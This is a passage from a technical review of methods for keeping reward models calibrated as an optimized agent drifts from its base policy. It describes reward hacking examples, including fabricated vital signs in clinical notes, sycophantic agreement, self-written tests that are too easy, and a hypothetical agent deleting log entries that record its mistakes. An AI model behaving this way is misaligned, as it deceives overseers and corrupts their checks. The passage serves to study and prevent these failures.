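| Envelope | 37.5% | 1.6 |

The paper recommends a distribution called the envelope. The envelope assigns each action the highest probability that any plausible policy would give it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. In the example, the highest shares are 60% for the bad actions and nearly 100% for the others, which rescale to 37.5% and 62.5%. A coding theory theorem by Shtarkov shows that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor. However, most of the improvement in the table comes from sampling the optimized agent instead of the base policy.

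The developer doesn't know the true probabilities, so the paper assumes limits on the typical size and the range of the scorer's errors, though it acknowledges that developers usually can't verify these limits. The envelope then depends only on how likely the agent optimized against the current scorer is to produce each output. To sample from the envelope, the developer draws outputs from that agent and randomly discards some, with common outputs more likely to be discarded than rare ones. This gives more weight to outputs that could become common if the scorer turned out to be wrong about them.

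The paper also uses a simple model to calculate how many labels are needed when the outputs to label come from different sources. In this model, the base policy produces K different bad outputs with a total probability of ε, and each label corrects the score of only one output. Finding all K bad outputs takes on the order of K log K labels if outputs are drawn from the envelope, and no other source can do substantially better. Sampling from the base policy takes about 1/ε times as many. A scorer that generalizes from one bad output to similar ones would need fewer labels.

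### Testing the choice of labels

In the paper's first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. Another model scored the notes for completeness. Because its scoring guide rewarded documented vital signs, it overrated notes that contained invented vital signs. For each way of choosing which notes to label, the researchers collected eight labeled notes, had a third model rewrite the scoring guide to fix the errors the labels revealed, and trained the note writer against the revised scorer. They repeated this with three random seeds.

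| Result after 128 training updates | Labels from base policy | Labels from envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Average quality (0 to 1) | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Before training, 1.6% of notes had that many invented vital signs, and the average quality was 0.651. Labels from the base policy therefore left the scorer with an error that training made much worse.

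One pair of revised scoring guides shows how this could happen. Both discourage invented findings, but only the guide based on envelope samples gives a vital-signs section zero points for any fabricated set of numbers. The guide based on ordinary notes generally gives a section with a false claim one of its two points.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided the labels and judged the final notes. No physicians took part, so the results show how well training matched that model's standards. An earlier run with different models, including a different judge, gave a similar result. Severe fabrication reached 17.4% with base-policy labels and 0.2% with envelope labels, but that run used only one seed.

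The second experiment tested sycophancy in a setting simple enough to calculate the effect of optimization exactly. A model chose between the right and the wrong answer to a trivia question after the user had suggested the wrong one. Before optimization, it chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The scorer rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing against it with β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Each new label then replaced the score of one answer with its true value.

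| Source of the answers to label | Error rate after 256 draws | Average draws to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 33.5% | At least 14,200 |
| Optimized agent | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The base policy needs so many draws because it keeps producing right answers that are already labeled. A developer could skip labeling these repeats, so the two methods would differ less in the number of labels needed than in the number of draws. But the base policy's labels are also less useful. After 58 different answers were labeled, the error rate was still 36.9% with base-policy sampling, compared with 19.4% with the envelope.

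Labeling the optimized agent's own outputs, as in the ordinary re-labeling loop, also worked well in both experiments. After 64 training updates, severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 clinical notes with labels on the base policy's notes, 4 with labels on the envelope's notes and 1 with labels on the optimized agent's notes. The envelope and the optimized agent had supplied mostly the same notes for labeling, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about which source is better.

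The envelope has a clearer advantage when the scorer overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs, the optimized agent concentrated on the most overrated one. Labels from that agent corrected the score of that output but barely changed the scores of the other three, while 64 labels from the envelope removed nearly all the regret. A developer using the ordinary loop would probably discover such errors one at a time and need a new round of training for each. The simulation covered only a single round, so it did not test this.

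### Checking the highest-rated proposals

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* uses a simpler rule, which is to check the proposals that the scorer rates highest. The scorer is the predictor of research results described earlier, and checking a proposal means running the experiment, which can take dozens of GPU-hours. The researchers estimate that checking all 25,600 proposals from a typical training run could cost more than $16 million.

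The researchers instead began with the results of 100 experiments. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, they ran 31, 38 and 31 highly rated proposals from the current policy and added the results to the predictor's prompt. They call this on-policy calibration. Each update changes only the prompt, so the predictor doesn't need retraining. The 200 experiments and all the predictions cost about $40,000.

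To test the selection rule, the researchers trained other versions with the same number of experiments. The gains below are average reductions in the loss of newly trained language models on tasks held out from training, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| The 100 experiments added to the first 100 | Average real gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.1 |
| Random additional records, available from the start | 14.8 |
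| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.8 |

Random proposals from the current policy did worse than a fixed set of random records, so fresh labels aren't always better. Part of the difference came from one misleading experiment, in which a change to how a model processes nearby words happened to help. The predictor began to reward that change, which eventually made up 53% of the proposals for one family of models, even though it made those models worse on average. A single human approval could mislead an approval scorer in the same way, so it makes sense to label several similar actions before rewarding a whole type of action.

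Checking the top-rated proposals also caught an error early. The predictor overrated a change to the number of tokens processed per update in one family of models. The first check ran seven proposals with this change, and five made the model worse. The predictor then began to penalize the change, which fell from a peak of 45% of training proposals for that family to 8% by step 64. Random selection missed the change in its first batch, and the change reached 80% of proposals before the correction took effect.

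The researchers also scored the same proposals with both the original and the updated records, which separates the effect of the new results from differences between the trained policies. At step 96, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 46% of the time with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

For an approval scorer, the equivalent would be to have people review the current agent's highest-scoring actions. This can expose overrated actions but not underrated ones. The approval rate among these actions also doesn't represent the agent's actions as a whole, so developers would still need random audits to estimate the overall rate.

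### When to start a new round

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that retraining the scorer after every update to the agent would be desirable but takes too much computation. Developers therefore have to let some error build up as the agent changes between rounds of retraining.

A fixed schedule is the simplest solution and has the most evidence. Bai and colleagues used roughly weekly updates, and the research predictor received new results at three preset steps. Both approaches worked better than keeping the old data, but neither team compared intervals. The error that random selection missed gives some idea of the harm from waiting, since a correction at step 40 instead of step 16 let a harmful change become almost twice as common. The right interval depends on how fast the agent changes, so a schedule that suits one training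 run may be too slow for another.

A developer could instead start a new round when the agent's KL divergence from an earlier policy reaches a set limit. Measuring the divergence requires no labels, and the developer can monitor it throughout training. The bound on regret suggests measuring from the policy that supplied the latest labels, because those labels need to cover the agent's current actions. None of the experiments above tested such a trigger, and the available results don't point to one safe limit. Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies collapsed beyond about 200 nats, but later ones did not. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarization policy was still good at 18 nats. In the example of rare bad actions, by contrast, the approval rate falls from 45% to 18% within only 2.1 nats. KL divergence also can't detect changes in the incoming requests or in reviewers' standards.

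Error-based triggers respond directly to signs of miscalibration. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a related rule that a chatbot's developers adopted after a failed update. A reward model trained on data from real users predicted that the new version would win 70.7% of comparisons, when successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal data, predicted only 43.7%, and user engagement fell. The developers now treat unusually high predictions, or a large disagreement between the two models, as a warning sign. The rule needs no new labels, but the evidence for it is a single failure examined afterwards, and it would miss an error that both models share.

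Audited error is more direct, but small audits reliably detect only large changes. Suppose a developer audits 100 actions with a score of 0.9 each week and starts a new round of labeling after 18 or more rejections. If the score is still correct, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% each week. If the real approval rate has fallen to 75%, the audit will detect the drop about 96% of the time. But if it has fallen only to 85%, the audit will miss the drop about three times in four. Auditing more actions would help, as would combining results from several weeks, provided the agent hasn't changed during those weeks.

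Since no one has compared these triggers directly, a cautious developer could combine them. The developer would collect labels on a batch of actions from each newly optimized agent before release, and would pause long training runs for labeling whenever KL divergence reached a set limit. Audits would continue after release because users and their requests may change even if the agent doesn't. With best-of-n selection, the developer would need a new batch whenever n, the scorer's ranking or the underlying model changes.

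## What can be done without collecting new labels?

A developer who can't collect new labels can reweight the old ones, make the scorer more cautious, or optimize the agent less. Reweighting can restore calibration if the base policy already took the relevant actions fairly often. Cautious scores and weaker optimization limit the damage from overrated actions, but neither shows what people think of actions nobody has reviewed. Researchers have tested these methods on text, proteins and text-message reminders, so the evidence for approval scorers is again indirect.

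### Reweighting old labels

An optimized agent often takes the same actions as the base policy in different proportions. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each old decision more or less heavily, depending on how much more common its action has become:

w(a) = π(a) / π₀(a)

The developer multiplies the log loss of each old decision by its weight and refits the scorer. On average, the weighted loss on the base policy's actions equals the ordinary loss on the optimized agent's actions. This holds only if people still judge each action as they did before and the base policy had some chance of taking every action the agent now takes.

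In the example of routine and unusual requests, a log of 1,000 old decisions contains 400 routine proposals at a score of 0.9, of which people approved 380, and 50 unusual ones, of which they approved 25. Best-of-16 selection raises the share of routine requests with a proposal at 0.9 from 80% to 100%, so those decisions get a weight of 1.25. For unusual requests the share rises from 10% to 81.5%, so the weight is 8.15. The weighted approval rate is

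(380 × 1.25 + 25 × 8.15) / (400 × 1.25 + 50 × 8.15) ≈ 75%

This is the approval rate after selection, and the developer has found it without new labels. The scorer doesn't need the request type as an input. The developer can estimate the weights by drawing more candidates for each logged request and counting how many score 0.9.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because 50 decisions now carry almost half the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of this loss of precision, and it is about 209 for the 450 decisions at 0.9.

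Reweighting existing labels can at best work as well as collecting a round of new ones, so it can't correct a scorer that is too simple to represent what people want.

### When the weights explode

The method becomes unreliable when optimization makes very rare actions common. In the earlier example, optimization raises the share of bad actions, which people always reject, from 1% to 60%. Each bad action in the log gets a weight of 60, and each of the others gets 0.4. A thousand old decisions then carry only about as much information as 28 unweighted ones.

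With only 100 old decisions, the estimate depends on how many bad actions the log happens to contain. With one bad action, the weighted approval rate is about 18%, which is correct. With two, it falls to 11%. The log has a 37% chance of containing none, and then the estimate stays near 45% with no sign that it is wrong. If one action in a million is bad and optimization raises that share to half, each bad action gets a weight of 500,000, but a log of 1,000 decisions has only a 0.1% chance of containing one.

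If the base policy could never have taken an action, perhaps because it lacked a tool that the agent now has, the weight is undefined because its denominator is zero. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the weights for text always exist. But they can be enormous, because the weight for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). If a new policy is 10% more likely than the base policy to choose each token of a 106-token answer, the weight for the whole answer is 1.1¹⁰⁶, or about 24,000.

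That paper applies importance weighting to a reward model trained on pairs of answers, so each weight is the product of two such ratios:

w = [π(a₁) / π₀(a₁)] × [π(a₂) / π₀(a₂)]

Its error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. To control this, the researchers cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. A pair can then count at most 1.0023 times as much as a pair with a ratio of 1. Pairs that the new policy would almost never write can lose more weight, but even a ratio of e⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes about 0.90. The pairs are therefore weighted much more equally than they would be under the unadjusted formula.

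The method retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the base policy, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, used in place of human judges, compared the policies' answers with reference answers.

| Policy and task | Win rate with standard training | Win rate with the new method |
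|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large, but most of them may not come from the weights. In a separate experiment with one random seed, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. The remaining 4 points could come from the weights, from chance, or from replacing the reward model with a newly trained one whose accidental errors differ. A run with equal weights would help separate these explanations, but none was reported. In a small two-dimensional simulation with unmodified weights, the method came close to the best possible policy, so the principle works when the old data cover the new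 actions.

### Wider uncertainty for unfamiliar actions

A developer can report how uncertain a score is instead of correcting it. Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the developer measures the model's errors on held-out data and finds the size that 90% of them don't exceed. The interval for each new prediction extends that far above and below it.

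The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, and this requirement fails when a model chooses its own test cases. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) extended the method to protein design, where a model learns from measured proteins and then proposes new ones that it predicts will be better. They call this feedback covariate shift, meaning that the training data influence which inputs come next, but the relationship between an input and its outcome stays fixed.

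For a proposed protein, the procedure tries each possible outcome in turn. It adds the protein and that outcome to the data, and measures how badly a model trained on the other data points would predict each point. It then weights these errors by

probability of the point under the design procedure / its probability in the training data

The numerator uses the design procedure that would have resulted from training on the other points. An outcome stays in the set if its error is no larger than the weighted 90% cutoff. These sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, for any model and any amount of data, provided the training distribution could have produced every design. The 90% is an average over repetitions of the whole process, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular protein.

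The sets widen for unfamiliar designs because a new case also has a weight, and its error is unknown. In a simpler version with separate held-out data, the set is infinite if the new case has more than 10% of the total weight. Suppose a new action has a weight of 60, like the rare bad actions above, and the held-out actions have an average weight of 1. With 100 held-out actions, the new one has 60/160, or 37.5%, of the total, so the method can't rule out any outcome. Bringing its share down to 10% would take 540 held-out actions.

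Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness was already known. They trained a model on 96 to 384 of them and chose new variants with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), which is the exponential formula with λ in place of β. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed between about 90% and 92.4% at every λ tested. But the intervals widened as λ increased, and at the largest λ, many of those based on 96 or 192 training points spanned the entire range of measured brightness.

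The intervals can also show when to stop optimizing. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness continued to rise with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the intervals became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of one of the original proteins. In another experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of the designs had infinitely wide intervals at the strongest setting, and the researchers suggested stopping at a weaker one.

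### Applying the guarantee to approvals

For a yes-or-no approval, the only informative prediction sets are "approve" and "reject". The set "either" is always correct, so it gives the developer no information. If people approve an action 70% of the time, a set meant to be right 90% of the time will often have to be "either", even when the scorer's probability is exactly correct.

If a developer lets an action run only when its set is "approve", 90% coverage over all actions doesn't mean that people would approve 90% of the actions that run. Suppose 80% of actions get the set "either", which is always correct, and the other 20% get "approve", which is correct half the time. Coverage is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, but people would reject half of the actions that run. The developer would need a separate guarantee for those actions, or a confidence interval for the approval rate of a group of actions.

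Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each logged action under the old and new policies. The full procedure would be impractical for a large model, since 500 logged decisions with two possible outcomes could require about 1,000 retrained scorers, each with its own optimized agent. The developer can avoid this retraining by splitting the log, using one part to train the scorer and agent and the other only to calculate the sets. Both procedures require people's standards to stay the same.

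### Combining several scorers

An ensemble is a group of scorers trained for the same task. If an action scores highly only because of one scorer's accidental error, the others should disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k scores:

mean = (1/k) Σ sᵢ(a)

worst case = the lowest sᵢ(a)

variance-penalized = mean − λ × variance of the scores

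Here λ sets the penalty for disagreement. In a hypothetical example, five scorers all give an ordinary action a score of 0.45. The table compares this action with two bad actions, using λ = 0.5.

| Action | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 from all five | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bad, scorers disagree | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
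| Bad, scorers agree | 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the scorers disagree, taking the mean still selects the bad action, but the other two rules do not. When all five scorers make the same error, none of the three rules helps.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They found no overoptimization when they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its mean score minus a penalty for variance. With the reversed labels, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% over the average single model, but selecting by the mean score alone still led to overoptimization.

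In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. Most of the benefit came from the first four reward models, so a developer might not need a large ensemble.

The five models learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained model. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training data. These differences can expose some accidental errors, but not a mistake that all five models get from the data or the pretrained model.

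*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but the policy could still exploit errors that all the members shared. A developer could also vary the model family, the inputs or the group of people who supplied the labels, though none of these guarantees independent errors.

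Another problem with cautious scores is that they are no longer approval probabilities. Suppose five scorers are right on average about an action with a 0.70 probability of approval, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the five scores averages about 0.64, so an escalation threshold calculated from costs would send too many actions to review. The developer can use the cautious score to choose the action, but needs a separately calibrated score to decide whether to run it.

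### Choosing improvements that old data can check

The researchers who documented spurious gains in published studies have also proposed a way to avoid some of them. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, choose a new policy partly by how well old data can confirm that it is better. Their method needs data from decisions that involved some random choice, with known probabilities. It estimates the improvement in the average outcome from N held-out decisions as

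(1/N) Σ yᵢ (wᵢ − 1)

where yᵢ is the outcome and wᵢ is again the new policy's probability of the decision divided by the old policy's. Dividing this estimate by its standard error gives a z-score, which measures how clearly the improvement stands out from noise.

A policy that differs greatly from the old one has a few very large weights, so its estimated improvement is noisy. The method therefore calculates a range of policies that trade predicted improvement against the expected z-score. With two options, the change in a person's chance of getting one is proportional to its predicted benefit divided by the variance of the estimate, until that chance reaches 0 or 1. The most cautious policies make small changes and keep some randomness.

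The researchers tested the method on data from a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy patients to receive one of 22 text-message reminders or no message. A model trained on part of the data predicted that choosing the best message for each patient would raise flu vaccinations by 20%. On held-out patients, the estimated increase was only 3.5%, too small to distinguish from chance. The new method produced a policy with a similar estimated increase that was statistically significant. A more cautious policy achieved about half the increase, but the evidence for that increase was stronger.

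The model's own predictions for these policies remained far too high, even though the method helped find a policy whose improvement held up on other data. An approval scorer would still need recalibration before its output could serve as a probability.

This approach suits an agent that chooses from a few options, such as tools or message templates. It is harder to apply to free-form actions, because each has a tiny probability under the base policy. Even with few options, the estimate would be unreliable if the agent switched to one the base policy rarely chose.

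### Selecting from fewer candidates

The simplest way to limit overrating is to optimize less. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For best-of-n sampling, the developer can lower n, but needs to know how far to lower it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper describes reward hacking as inevitable, but the familiar rise and fall is only one of the four patterns the theorem allows.

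The theorem is also too broad, since it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose people approve every action in the lowest 30% of scores, none in the next 60%, every action between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and none in the top 1%. The approval rate under best-of-n is then 0.3ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. It changes direction twice rather than once, falling from 39% for one candidate to 26% for two, rising to 71% for 25, and falling to 37% for 100. The claim holds for best-of-n if the approval rate of actions changes direction at most once as their score rises.

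The same work introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best n. It uses the curve Q(u) from the earlier discussion of selection, which gives the average true reward at each rank u. The best n is where another candidate neither helps nor hurts:

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Suppose an action's score equals its rank, and the approval rate equals the score up to 0.99 but is zero above that. The approval rate under best-of-n sampling is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

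| Candidates per request | Average score | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 36% |

The maximum is a tie between 9 and 10 candidates. HedgeTune would find it, but the score there would still be about 10 points too high.

To estimate Q, the developer needs the score and the true reward for the same actions. The researchers suggest getting the true reward from a more expensive model. For approvals, the old log can supply the true reward, because best-of-n only selects among actions that the base policy already produces. The developer would draw extra candidates for each logged request, without labeling them, to see where the logged action ranks among them.

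The log must include enough top-ranked actions, though. In this example, 200 random decisions have a 13% chance of including none from the faulty top 1%. The estimated approval rate would then seem to rise indefinitely as n grows, and HedgeTune would return a dangerously large n. Plotting the whole estimated curve is also safer than solving the equation once, because the curve may turn more than once.

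HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favors high scores. The researchers tested these methods with small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The right setting kept the true reward near its peak in cases where it rose and then fell, but no optimization was best when the small model was consistently wrong.

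### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent can also take an action now because it will make later scores higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by giving each step credit for the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a narrower objective in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval of that step:

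ordinary credit = reward now + all later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + approval of this step

The overseer can consider long-term consequences when judging a step, but training doesn't reward the agent for what actually happens later. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model when the program passed the model's tests, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA prevented this by judging the tests when the model wrote them, without giving them credit for the program's later success.

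Suppose an agent can either leave a log file alone, which scores 0.8, or delete the entries that show its mistakes, which scores 0.6. Its next action will score 0.7 if the entries are still there and 0.99 if they are gone. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favors deleting the entries (0.6 + 0.99 = 1.59) over leaving the file alone (0.8 + 0.7 = 1.50). MONA compares only the first scores, 0.8 and 0.6, so it favors leaving the file alone.

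But MONA still trains the agent to take steps that score highly, so it doesn't help when the scorer overrates the step itself, for example by giving the deletion 0.95. The agent also misses useful plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognize as valuable. And if the overseer waits to see the results before approving a step, the agent again has a reason to influence those results.

### Which method fits which failure?

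None of these methods can detect a change in what people approve of, because old labels reflect only the old standards. For the other failures, the choice of method depends mainly on what the old log contains.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted refitting | A changed mix of requests or actions, if the base policy took those actions often enough | Old labels, and each action's probability under both policies |
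| Conformal prediction for designed inputs | Rare or unfamiliar actions; widens the uncertainty but doesn't correct the score | Held-out old labels and the same probabilities |
| Ensemble with a cautious score | Rare or new actions that only some scorers overrate | Old labels and several separately trained scorers |
| Inference-aware policy optimization | Predicted gains that depend on rarely tried actions | Old decisions with known, nonzero probabilities, partly held out |
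| HedgeTune | Rare overrated actions and a changed mix of requests, under best-of-n | Scores and decisions for the same base-policy actions, including top-ranked ones |
| MONA | Plans that raise later scores, but not overrating of a single step | A reliable approval score for every step |
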